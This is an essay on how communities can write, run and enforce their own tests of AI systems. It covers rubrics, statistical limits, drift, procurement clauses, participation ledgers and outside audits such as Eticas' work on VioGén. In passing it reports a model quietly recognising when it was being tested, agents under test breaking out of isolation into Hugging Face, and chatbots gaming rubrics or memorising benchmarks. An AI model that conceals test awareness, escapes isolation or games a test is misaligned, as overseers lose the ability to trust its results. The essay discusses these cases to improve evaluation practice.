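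Another student, Ximena, objected when the model classed "Math pisses me off" as off-task, because she had been "talking about math but not in a good way". This objection is harder to judge, because students have a reason to deny that they were off-task and a teacher may reasonably want to know how much of the talk was about solving the problem. Ximena knows best what she meant, but she may not be the best judge of what the teacher should count. Four students are enough to show that a category is missing, but too few to show how often its absence matters.

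### Can a model do the scoring?

Once a community has written a rubric, it will usually want to apply it to more answers than its members can read. Johnson and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of a researcher who had run the workshops, using 50 new AI-generated images of each object. Both used the same rubric, and an image passed only if it met every criterion. They agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of the images, depending on the object.

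GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the images were bad. For five of the six objects, a judge that rejected every image without looking would have agreed with the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did.

| Object | Images that passed, by hand | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
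| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

A tester should report agreement on good and bad images separately, as Johnson and colleagues do, because a judge that rejects everything would be right about every bad image but would never recognise a good one. GPT-4o recognised 87 per cent of the good saree images but only 22 per cent of the good board game images.

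Because an image must meet every criterion, small errors add up. If a judge is right 95 per cent of the time on each of eight criteria, and its errors are independent, it will accept only 66 per cent of perfect images. GPT-4o's accuracy also varied between criteria, matching the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white but only 39 per cent on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern.

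Dropping the criteria that the model judges badly would make the test more reliable but less valid, because many of them concerned features that participants considered especially important. It makes more sense to let the model check the colour and have a person check the braille.

Another approach is to train the judge on a community's own ratings. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* did this for three disability organisations, which represent blind people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and people with dwarfism in the United States. The researchers aimed to collect 300 ratings of AI-generated images, on a scale from 1 to 5, from each organisation's lead. They then trained a separate scorer for each organisation and tested it on about 100 new images.

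The researchers compared each scorer's ranking of the new images with the lead's, again using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order. The results were 0.22 for the Kenyan blind organisation, 0.35 for the Kenyan short-stature organisation and 0.50 for the American one. The same model scored about zero without this training, so training on the ratings clearly helped. The trained scorers also did better than the best existing measure, which scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34 respectively, but the samples were small and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

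The scorers may still be useful for a first selection. The untrained model let through 95 to 100 per cent of the images the leads considered bad, while the trained scorers let through 20 to 50 per cent of them and kept 69 to 90 per cent of the good ones. But the researchers had removed the most offensive images before the leads saw them, to spare them distress, so nobody knows how the scorers would handle the worst images.

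### One person's questions

Professional benchmarks can also depend heavily on who wrote them. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge. They found 128 questions about Colombia, of which 117 asked when a municipality was founded. One contributor wrote all 117, about one in 37 of the test's questions. A model could answer nearly all the Colombian questions knowing only when the country's municipalities were founded, even though a count of questions by country would suggest that Colombia was well covered. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4 per cent of the test concerned the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

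Zahra and colleagues also sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. English was the language of 76 per cent of the conversations, but of only an estimated 26 per cent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the sample comes from an earlier period of the site and the proportions may have changed.

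The other half of the audit is less convincing. Zahra and colleagues wrote a rubric with six signs that a question is culturally narrow, such as whether it demands a single correct answer. Two people scored 52 questions independently. After discussing their differences, they agreed closely on the single-answer sign, but their agreement on two of the others was still worse than chance. The researchers also wrote 50 questions that did much better on the rubric than SimpleQA, as expected of questions written to show that this was possible. They call for communities to define what counts as correct, but no community helped write their rubric. The audit's counts of questions and languages are still good evidence because anyone can repeat them.

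A community can avoid the Colombian problem by limiting how many questions each person writes and recording who wrote each one. Its choice of representatives also determines which experiences the questions cover. Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own networks and ran every workshop in English, so someone in Kerala who speaks only Malayalam could not have taken part.

### Sixty answers without a mistake

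Suppose a clinic asks a health chatbot 60 questions about babies with a fever, and every answer is safe. Sixty questions are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate.

Let p be the true share of unsafe answers. The chance that one answer is safe is 1 − p, so the chance that all 60 are safe is (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

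(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

After 60 safe answers in a row, the chatbot could still give an unsafe answer up to about 5 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, here 3/60. If 1,000 parents asked the chatbot about a fever, as many as 49 could get bad advice. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 safe answers in a row, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

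Small tests are much better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. If a chatbot fails 10 per cent of the time, a 20-question test has an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one failure. One dangerous answer shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

The same uncertainty affects the three-language test. The Tigrinya success rate was 55 per cent on 200 questions, so the true rate is probably between about 48 and 62 per cent, well below the 80 per cent minimum in the proposed compromise. If the charity had written only 30 Tigrinya questions, the range would have been 37 to 73 per cent. The Polish score of 85 per cent, also on 200 questions, is closer to the minimum. Its range is 80 to 90 per cent, so the Polish answers may have passed partly by luck. The city and the claimants should agree beforehand how to handle close results, and the simplest solution is to write more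 questions.

These ranges assume that each question is independent, which is rarely true. Suppose ten Tigrinya speakers write 20 questions each, and results on questions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 because people tend to ask about their own problems. The 200 questions then contain about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the range widens to 43 to 67 per cent. Adding ten more authors who write 20 questions each would narrow the range more than getting another 20 questions from each of the first ten.

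These calculations also hold only if the questions resemble what people actually ask. If the clinic picked easy questions, 3,000 safe answers would be very weak evidence that the system is safe in use.

### Noise or a finding?

People who share a culture or a disability still judge things differently. In Johnson and colleagues' workshops, participants disagreed about whether 33 per cent of the images were appropriate. Such disagreement is sometimes noise, for example when a scorer is tired or misreads an answer. It can also be a finding, when people understand the answer but need different things from it.

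Noise in labels usually disappears when people check them again. The adults who labelled the maths lessons had been inconsistent about what counted as a question. After the researchers corrected this and clarified their definitions, GPT-5.1's score on that category rose from 0.72 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Most of the model's apparent error had come from the adults' labels.

The reliability of a community's test can be hard to judge because a rater's standard may change. The lead of the Kenyan blind organisation rated a set of images, then rated some of them again six months later. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most changes were small, and in several cases the lead gave a lower score after noticing a detail such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers think the lead's judgement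 had become more refined. They may well be right, but a changing standard is still a problem for a test, because an image generator could score worse in its second year without having changed. Including some old images in each new round would show whether the standard had changed.

Adding scorers only reduces noise. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) found that, for labelling objects in images, the benefit levels off after about six to eight people. Consensus fell when the group was split between two labelling conventions, and adding people would then only enlarge both sides. Judgements about safety can require far more scorers. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of scorers for one safety dataset rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each scorer behaved across items. Few communities can find 100 people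 to score the same answer, so most should be wary of ranking two chatbots on a small difference.

Replacing the community with experts or language models would not remove the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) found that experts who tested mental health chatbots disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks and norms. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to between 10 and 20 per cent of the samples.

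When scorers disagree, a community can often find out why by asking for their reasons. If one says "I missed that line", the disagreement is noise and the scorer can correct the score. If both read the line and still disagree, it helps to check whether the split follows age, language, disability or another trait that people share. If it does, an average score will hide what each group wants.

Johnson and colleagues left strongly disputed criteria out of their rubrics, including whether a guide cane with red tape on it was acceptable. In Britain, red bands on a white cane mean that the user is deaf and blind, which may be why some participants accepted it. Deafblind people are a small minority of blind people, so a majority vote could easily have treated their cane as a mistake. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns of this problem with methods that treat consensus as correct and disagreement as error. Leaving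 the criterion out avoids calling the cane wrong, but then the test can't detect a model that never draws a red-banded cane. A separate item could ask for a deafblind person's cane and check for the red bands.

### Drift and rehearsed answers

A test can gradually stop checking for the problem that prompted it. For example, the complaint from the Tigrinya speaker whom the chatbot told to wait might become the criterion "gives the correct deadline", and later "mentions a deadline", because an automated judge can check that more easily. Each change seems minor, but an answer with the wrong deadline would now pass.

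The simplest check is to score the original bad answer with the finished rubric. If that answer passes, the rubric has drifted from its original purpose. Claimants can also judge each of 30 answers as a whole, without looking at the rubric, and compare their verdicts with its scores. In a similar check, Johnson and colleagues found that their rubrics matched the majority's verdict on over 80 per cent of the workshop images. But as they point out, the participants' verdicts on those images had helped shape the rubrics, so a fair check would need new images and new verdicts.

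Developers can also train a model on the test itself, either deliberately or because the questions are in text they collect from the web. Zahra and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers from one benchmark appeared in its training data. A high score on such a benchmark may reflect memory rather than ability.

A chatbot can pass a test just by learning the rubric. If the benefits chatbot learns to add "report this change now" to every answer, it will meet that criterion for the parent whose son has turned 18, but it will also send hundreds of people to the office for no reason. The claimants therefore need some questions where there is nothing to report. They can also publish half of their questions and keep the rest secret. If the two halves are equally difficult and the chatbot does much better on the published half, it has probably seen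 those questions before. The public can't inspect the secret questions, so someone whom both the city and the claimants trust should check them.

Inkstain's *Quoting Nathan Mathias and Megan Price* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Matias and Price cite scholars of consumer protection and environmental governance who describe transparency as a race between people who advance science and people who try to prevent it. In this race, those who want transparency have to keep finding ways around new barriers. A community should therefore budget for new questions every year rather than treat the test as finished.

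Some systems also behave differently for different people, or when they are being tested. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* warns that laboratory tests and population surveys tend to miss harms to small groups when a product is personalised for each user. A chatbot that does well when tested with a new account may do badly with a claimant whose long history it remembers. Zahra and colleagues report that, in 7.6 per cent of the turns in one audit, Anthropic found signs that its model had recognised a test without saying so. Questions in claimants' own words, including their spelling mistakes, are probably harder to recognise as tests than exam-style questions.

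### What to leave to specialists

Some failures are too rare for a community to find by asking questions. To rule out a disaster that happens more than once in 100,000 answers, a community would need to see about 300,000 answers without one. Specialists can search for the disaster by generating thousands of variations on a dangerous situation and concentrating on those that come closest to failure. They may find the worst answers this way, but they can't learn from the search how often ordinary users would get them.

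Statistical bias is also hard to see from individual cases. A claimant knows about one letter, and an advice charity about a few hundred. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct claims in one group and 7 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need about 2,200 correct claims from each group. Usually only the city has that many claims and a record of which were correct.

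AI agents are difficult to test because a single task can involve hundreds of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, if errors are independent. The agent may correct some of its errors, so somebody has to read the whole record to see which ones did damage. The tester also needs an isolated copy of the computers the agent will use, and keeping it isolated can be hard, as it was in July when agents under test broke into Hugging Face.

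Communities can still decide what the specialists should look for.

| Problem | What the community decides | What the specialists do |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disasters | Which outcomes are unacceptable, such as telling a parent to wait when a baby is hard to wake | Search for situations that produce them |
| Hidden bias | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap is tolerable | Run the system on past cases and measure the errors |
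| Agents' long tasks | Which actions need a person's permission, and which losses would be hardest to repair | Run complete tasks in isolation and examine the records |

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that in health care, communities should have real authority over the evaluation criteria, the measures of success and whether to use a system. People can exercise authority over the first two without being able to do the statistics. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* describes a project to revise a risk score that decides which homeless people get priority for housing. It reports that Black people who had been homeless held decision-making roles, alongside people who worked in homelessness services. The project aimed to make the score reflect vulnerabilities that Black people experience and that the old version captured poorly.

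Specialists can misunderstand a criterion. For example, if an agent moves a claimant's appointment to the following week, a specialist may count the task as a success, while the claimant may know that the new date falls after the deadline. Before the full test, specialists should show the community a few dozen results in plain language, including clear failures and borderline cases, and ask whether each one is classified correctly.

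Communities will often want to say that something must never happen, but no test can prove that it never will. They need to choose a number instead, such as no failures in 3,000 realistic trials, and know that the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000.

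## What makes a developer or deployer act on a community's test?

When the invented city's benefits chatbot fails in Tigrinya, the claimants can show the city a success rate of 55 per cent and a list of bad answers. The city might send Tigrinya speakers to an interpreter until the developer repairs the chatbot, or it might thank the claimants, publish the results online and leave the chatbot running. Its choice depends mostly on what the city and the developer stand to lose by ignoring the result, so better statistics will not settle it.

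### Six levers

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can force | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone with the results | Nothing directly, but the owner may fear bad publicity | The owner waits for attention to fade |
| Adopt-or-explain | Whoever the owner promised an answer | A public reply with reasons | The reasons are polite and empty |
| Purchasing contract | The buyer, usually the deployer | Repairs, withheld payment or the end of the contract | The buyer wants the system and overlooks the failure |
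| Release gate | Whoever controls the move to a new version | A failed version stays out of use | Someone lowers the pass mark or skips the test |
| Regulator's order | An authority, if a law covers the system | Correction, a fine or withdrawal | It can take years |
| Power to pause | A named office or the community's representatives | The system stops at once | People who rely on it lose the service |

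A community can publish its test results without anyone's permission, and Weval makes this routine by rerunning tests on public models. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes an approach in which publicising an audit's results is itself the sanction. This works best on companies whose customers read the news. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software that led to fairer systems. A benefits office has no customers to lose, so bad publicity has to reach voters or a court before it affects the office. An adopt-or-explain rule, like the one in Tang and Green's engagement contract, at least requires the office to reply.

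Regulators can do more, but a legal duty to carry out "an audit" may produce a weak one. New York City requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites research showing that an audit might comply with that law and still assess bias incompletely. The tool's owner can then advertise that the tool passed, which critics call "audit washing". A community is better protected if the rule names the community's test and the result needed to pass it.

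### Writing the test into the contract

A city has the most influence over a developer before it signs a contract. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) explains how a buyer can turn a principle into a requirement and then into a clause. A clause might require that an official can overrule every recommendation and that the software logs the recommendation and the final decision. In the same way, the city could turn "serve all claimants fairly" into "answer at least 80 per cent of the claimants' test questions correctly in each language".

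*The urban right to AI* proposes that contracts name the office that can pause a system, demand corrections or end its use. Independent reviewers would also get access to the data, models, logs and staff, including those of important subcontractors. Without that access, the claimants could test the chatbot but not the model that selects claims for review.

The penalty also has to exceed the cost of the repair. Suppose the developer's fee is €300,000 and fixing the Tigrinya answers would cost €80,000. If the city holds back 10 per cent of the fee until the chatbot passes, the developer loses €30,000 by fixing nothing, which is €50,000 less than the repair would cost. If the city holds back 30 per cent, the developer would lose €90,000, so the repair is cheaper.

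The claimants still depend on the city to enforce the clause, and the city may prefer a faulty chatbot to none. Some legal systems, including England's, let a contract give an outsider the right to enforce one of its terms. The city could give this right to the advice charity that organised the test, though the charity would need money for a lawyer.

Amsterdam's purchasing strategy asks vendors to show how they will engage citizens throughout a project, according to *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025). The strategy was still in a testing phase because the city was working out how to evaluate such requirements. A vendor could presumably meet this requirement by holding workshops, even if it didn't act on what residents said.

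A brief search found no contract or law from 2025 or 2026 that makes a community-written test a condition of using an AI system. The closest match was a Canadian national standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Lexpert's *Accessibility Standards Canada debuts accessible and equitable standard for AI systems* reports that the committee that wrote it consisted mainly of people with disabilities and members of other disadvantaged groups. The standard covers organisations that develop, buy and deploy AI, but it is voluntary and no Canadian authority can enforce it, according to Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*. A public buyer could make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

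### When the vendor changes the model

A chatbot that passes the test in March may have changed by May. Its developer can rewrite its instructions, and the language model's supplier can replace the model, both without telling the city.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) lists the minimum terms a contract should set out in this situation: the schedule and cost of updates, what triggers a pause or a return to the earlier version, and which changes need new authorisation. The city should also require the developer to keep the earlier version available, since the city cannot go back to a model that has been withdrawn.

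A release gate then requires each new version to pass the test before anyone uses it. The city should also run the test on a schedule, in case of unannounced updates. But frequent testing causes false alarms. Suppose the chatbot's Polish answers are right 85 per cent of the time, the minimum is 80 per cent, and the city scores 200 new questions every week. The chatbot will fail by chance in about 2 per cent of weeks, so it has roughly a 70 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year even if it gets no worse. If a pause requires a second failure on another 200 questions, the chance of a mistaken pause falls below 3 per cent a year. For dangerous answers, it makes more sense to pause first and check afterwards.

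### The Participation Ledger

A release gate is useful to a community only if the community's complaint has become one of the tests. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes tracking this with a Participation Ledger, a machine-readable record linking what people contributed to what developers changed.

Each contribution, whether a complaint, a test question or a workshop comment, gets an entry recording the person's role, what they agreed to, how long the organisation may keep the material and what it paid. People can use a pseudonym and limit how others use their work. For example, they can allow a question to be used for testing but not for training, which would help to prevent a model from learning the answers before the test.

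When developers change the system, they must cite the contributions that prompted the change and link the change to a test. The test specifies the inputs, the expected behaviour and how to score the results, so that someone can repeat it on every later version. These links record what the developers say they changed and why, but do not prove that the contributions caused the change.

Two further kinds of ledger entry concern power and money. A Capability Voucher lets an authorised steward, often a community organisation, ask for a capability to be paused, or set conditions on its use. A Participation Credit records that someone's test is still useful, for example because it caught a fault in an update. The organisation that adopts the ledger decides how much a credit is worth.

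To discourage tampering, each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and can also include the previous entry's hash. If someone later rewrites an entry, its hash no longer matches. Hashes don't help if the developers never recorded an awkward complaint. Mushkani suggests that stewards co-sign changes, which would give them a chance to notice what is missing.

Mushkani traces an imagined complaint through the ledger. Residents at a workshop about a waterfront promenade use an image generator to picture possible designs and notice that the images leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator, acting as steward, records the prompt, the residents' explanation and the terms for reusing it. The developers rewrite a shared prompt template and add a rule that images must show ramps and continuous paths. They link this change to a test with fixed prompts and a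 rubric that the participants defined. The first version passes, and the organisation running the consultation switches it on.

A later version of the image generator fails the same test. The steward issues a voucher, and the organisation stops using the generator in its consultations until the developers repair it and it passes again. The people who contributed the test receive a credit without having to give their names.

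The pause is the most valuable step, but the ledger cannot carry it out. The organisation has to connect vouchers to its own release controls or to its contract with the supplier. Even then, a voucher affects only the systems the organisation controls, so the promenade's steward could not stop another city from using the faulty version.

Mushkani's model clause for such a contract requires the supplier to hand over the ledger, including the tests and their results, with every release and important update. Failing to do so is a serious breach. But a supplier could comply by handing over a complete record of a failed test. A city that wants to make release depend on the results would have to add that the new version must pass.

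### Missing records in Montréal

To see what such a ledger would need, Mushkani examined public documents from four participatory projects linked to Montréal. The projects covered image generation for public spaces, planning consultations, ratings of streets and squares, and a design tool called WeDesign+. The table shows how many of the four projects documented each item well enough to fill in a ledger entry.

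| Item | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the project recruited people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Participants' and intermediaries' roles | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Consent and privacy | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Payment | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Links from contributions to changes | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Only 4 of the 20 entries are complete. The projects were not careless, and the first produced more than 42,000 image annotations, but its documents do not connect any particular comment to a particular change in the system. Mushkani co-wrote papers on at least three of the four projects, so the criticism does not come from a rival. The projects may have kept better records privately, and Mushkani counted anything ambiguous as missing. Still, outsiders could not check from the public documents whether a participant had influenced anything.

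Mushkani has checked that sample entries fit the ledger's data format, but no one has tried the full design in deployment. A trial would need to test whether busy staff fill in the records and whether organisations obey a voucher when it is inconvenient. The records might endanger people who complain, so Mushkani proposes keeping sensitive material outside the ledger and storing only its hash inside, but this makes checking harder for outsiders. Organisations might also fill in every field without giving up any power.

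### Testing a system without its owner's help

A ledger requires the owner's cooperation, and many owners do not cooperate. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, has developed a method for these cases. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes its nine steps. The community and the auditors choose a system, study how it works in practice, map the people involved, check what information they can lawfully obtain, find allies and design the study. They then collect data, analyse it and recommend changes. Ideally, they know from the start how they will use the results, for example in a lawsuit or a campaign.

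How auditors test a system depends on their access to it. If the public can use the system, volunteers can share the results they normally get or follow a script, and auditors can create fake accounts or send automated queries. If only officials use it, auditors may have to rely on interviews and on comparing the system's predictions with what happened later. If auditors can obtain the code, they can inspect it.

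People in the EU can also request their own data under Article 15 of the GDPR. A charity could combine the replies from many claimants to look for patterns, but the claimants have to find one another first. Rights to official information can be weak in practice too. Civio, a Spanish investigative newsroom, documented 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish authorities had not complied with between 2015 and March 2025.

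Eticas spent years trying to get access to VioGén, the system that Spanish police use to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers answer questions about 35 risk factors, and the resulting score helps determine how much protection a woman receives. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) recounts that Eticas contacted the Interior Ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. Eticas offered to audit the system from the inside, confidentially and for free. Officials welcomed the idea, but the audit never happened.

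Eticas therefore worked from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived such violence. They interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public records of killings. More than 80 per cent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Police often asked the questions soon after an attack, and one woman had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. Thirty-five per cent of the women were never told their score.

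The audit also drew attention to the system's lowest category, "unappreciated" risk, which covered about 45 per cent of cases. Officers could change a score but left it unchanged 95 per cent of the time. The women objected that going to the police is itself dangerous because it can provoke the attacker.

The interviews are the stronger part of the audit, although Eticas acknowledges that the sample was small and not representative. The audit's records are not enough to show, as it claims, that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children who were later killed. The records cover who received a protection order, which also depends on a judge. Among women whose partners killed them after they had gone to the police, 48 of the 100 with children had received protection, compared with 6 of the 21 without. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The ministry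 refused Eticas access to data that could have settled the question.

### Did the audit change VioGén?

A new version, VioGén 2, came into use in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the system can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk and that police must enter more information about her. The audit had criticised the no-risk category. In a testimonial on Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, a web page that also asks for donations, the Ana Bella Foundation says the partnership contributed to the new version.

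That may be true, but it is hard to confirm. Officials told reporters that the update had long been planned. A 2024 New York Times investigation had also found that dozens of women with no-risk or low-risk scores were later murdered. The audit, the newspaper's investigation and the ministry's own plans may all have contributed. The changes that The Star lists do not include the independent audit that Eticas had asked for.

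Eticas's audit of RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, seems to have had less effect. In 2024 the audit found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability, as Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews, but the Blavatnik School of Government (2025) still listed RisCanvi as in use more than a year later. Dutch auditors, by contrast, obtained data on an algorithm for checking student grants and showed that it indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. *Can AI be Auditable?* says this access helped bring redress. Without such data, an outside audit mostly "raises flags", as Eticas told Computer Weekly, and somebody with more power has to follow them up.

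### Legal risks for testers

Fake accounts and automated queries often break a website's terms of use. In 2020 an American federal court held that researchers who broke such terms to test job sites for discrimination would not be committing a crime under the main federal hacking law. But a company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract, and the law differs between countries, so Eticas checks what is lawful before it designs an audit. Volunteers who donate their own results usually take less risk than those who run many false profiles.

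Testers also have duties to the people who help them. An audit of VioGén collects details that a violent former partner could use to find someone. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend written consent, removing names, addresses and workplaces, and replacing exact figures with ranges. A small charity should get legal advice before it collects anything, and its contract with any owner who cooperates should bar the owner from suing over agreed tests.

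### Who pays the testers?

Testers need funding, and the company being tested often has the most money. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that the way testers are paid affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

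Large online platforms in the EU pay for their own yearly audits, which the Digital Services Act requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) found significant inconsistencies in the audits' approaches and results, and no methods that could assess complex algorithms well. These problems may have more to do with vague rules than with who pays, but a company that chooses its auditor has little reason to pick a demanding one.

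Other funders have interests too. mySociety's *Community led AI audits* describes an EU-funded partnership with Eticas, and the European AI & Society Fund's *How the AI accountability Community of Practice helps collectively shape the direction* describes grants to groups that investigate AI harms and bring court cases over them. Such groups don't depend on the companies they test, but they have some reason to find harm if finding it helps them raise money. Eticas also sells audits to the owners of systems, so it may gain work if its external audits lead those owners to buy internal ones. Eticas says it publishes its data and method, which lets others check for bias in either direction.

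The tested company may pay for the test if it cannot use the payment to influence the result. The developer could pay into a fund before the test begins, and the advice charity could choose the testers and pay them the same whether the chatbot passes or fails. The charity should also have the right to publish the results without the developer's approval.

Mushkani's credits also need careful design. Paying testers only when a new version fails would encourage unreasonable questions, and paying them every time someone runs a test would encourage too many. Mushkani suggests caps, quality checks and a rule that a test must stay in use for several releases and affect whether versions pass. The last condition seems too strict, because a test can be useful even in a year when no version fails it. Paying testers a modest yearly fee for each test the community still wants would be simpler.

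### Keeping a test up to date

Running a test can cost far more than writing it. If each of the 600 questions for the benefits chatbot takes ten minutes to write, the work takes 100 hours and costs €2,500 at €25 an hour. If two people then spend three minutes each scoring every answer, one round takes 60 hours. Monthly rounds would cost €18,000 a year. The city could save money by leaving routine rounds to an automated judge that people have checked, and keeping full human scoring for major updates.

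The rubric also needs maintenance. If the deadline for reporting a change of household is cut from a month to two weeks, the old rubric will mark correct answers wrong and pass answers that cost families money. A benefits adviser should check the facts whenever the rules change, and claimants should replace questions that have leaked or that nobody asks any more. The developer may suggest removing a question, but claimants should have to agree, because the developer may most want to remove the questions its chatbot keeps failing.
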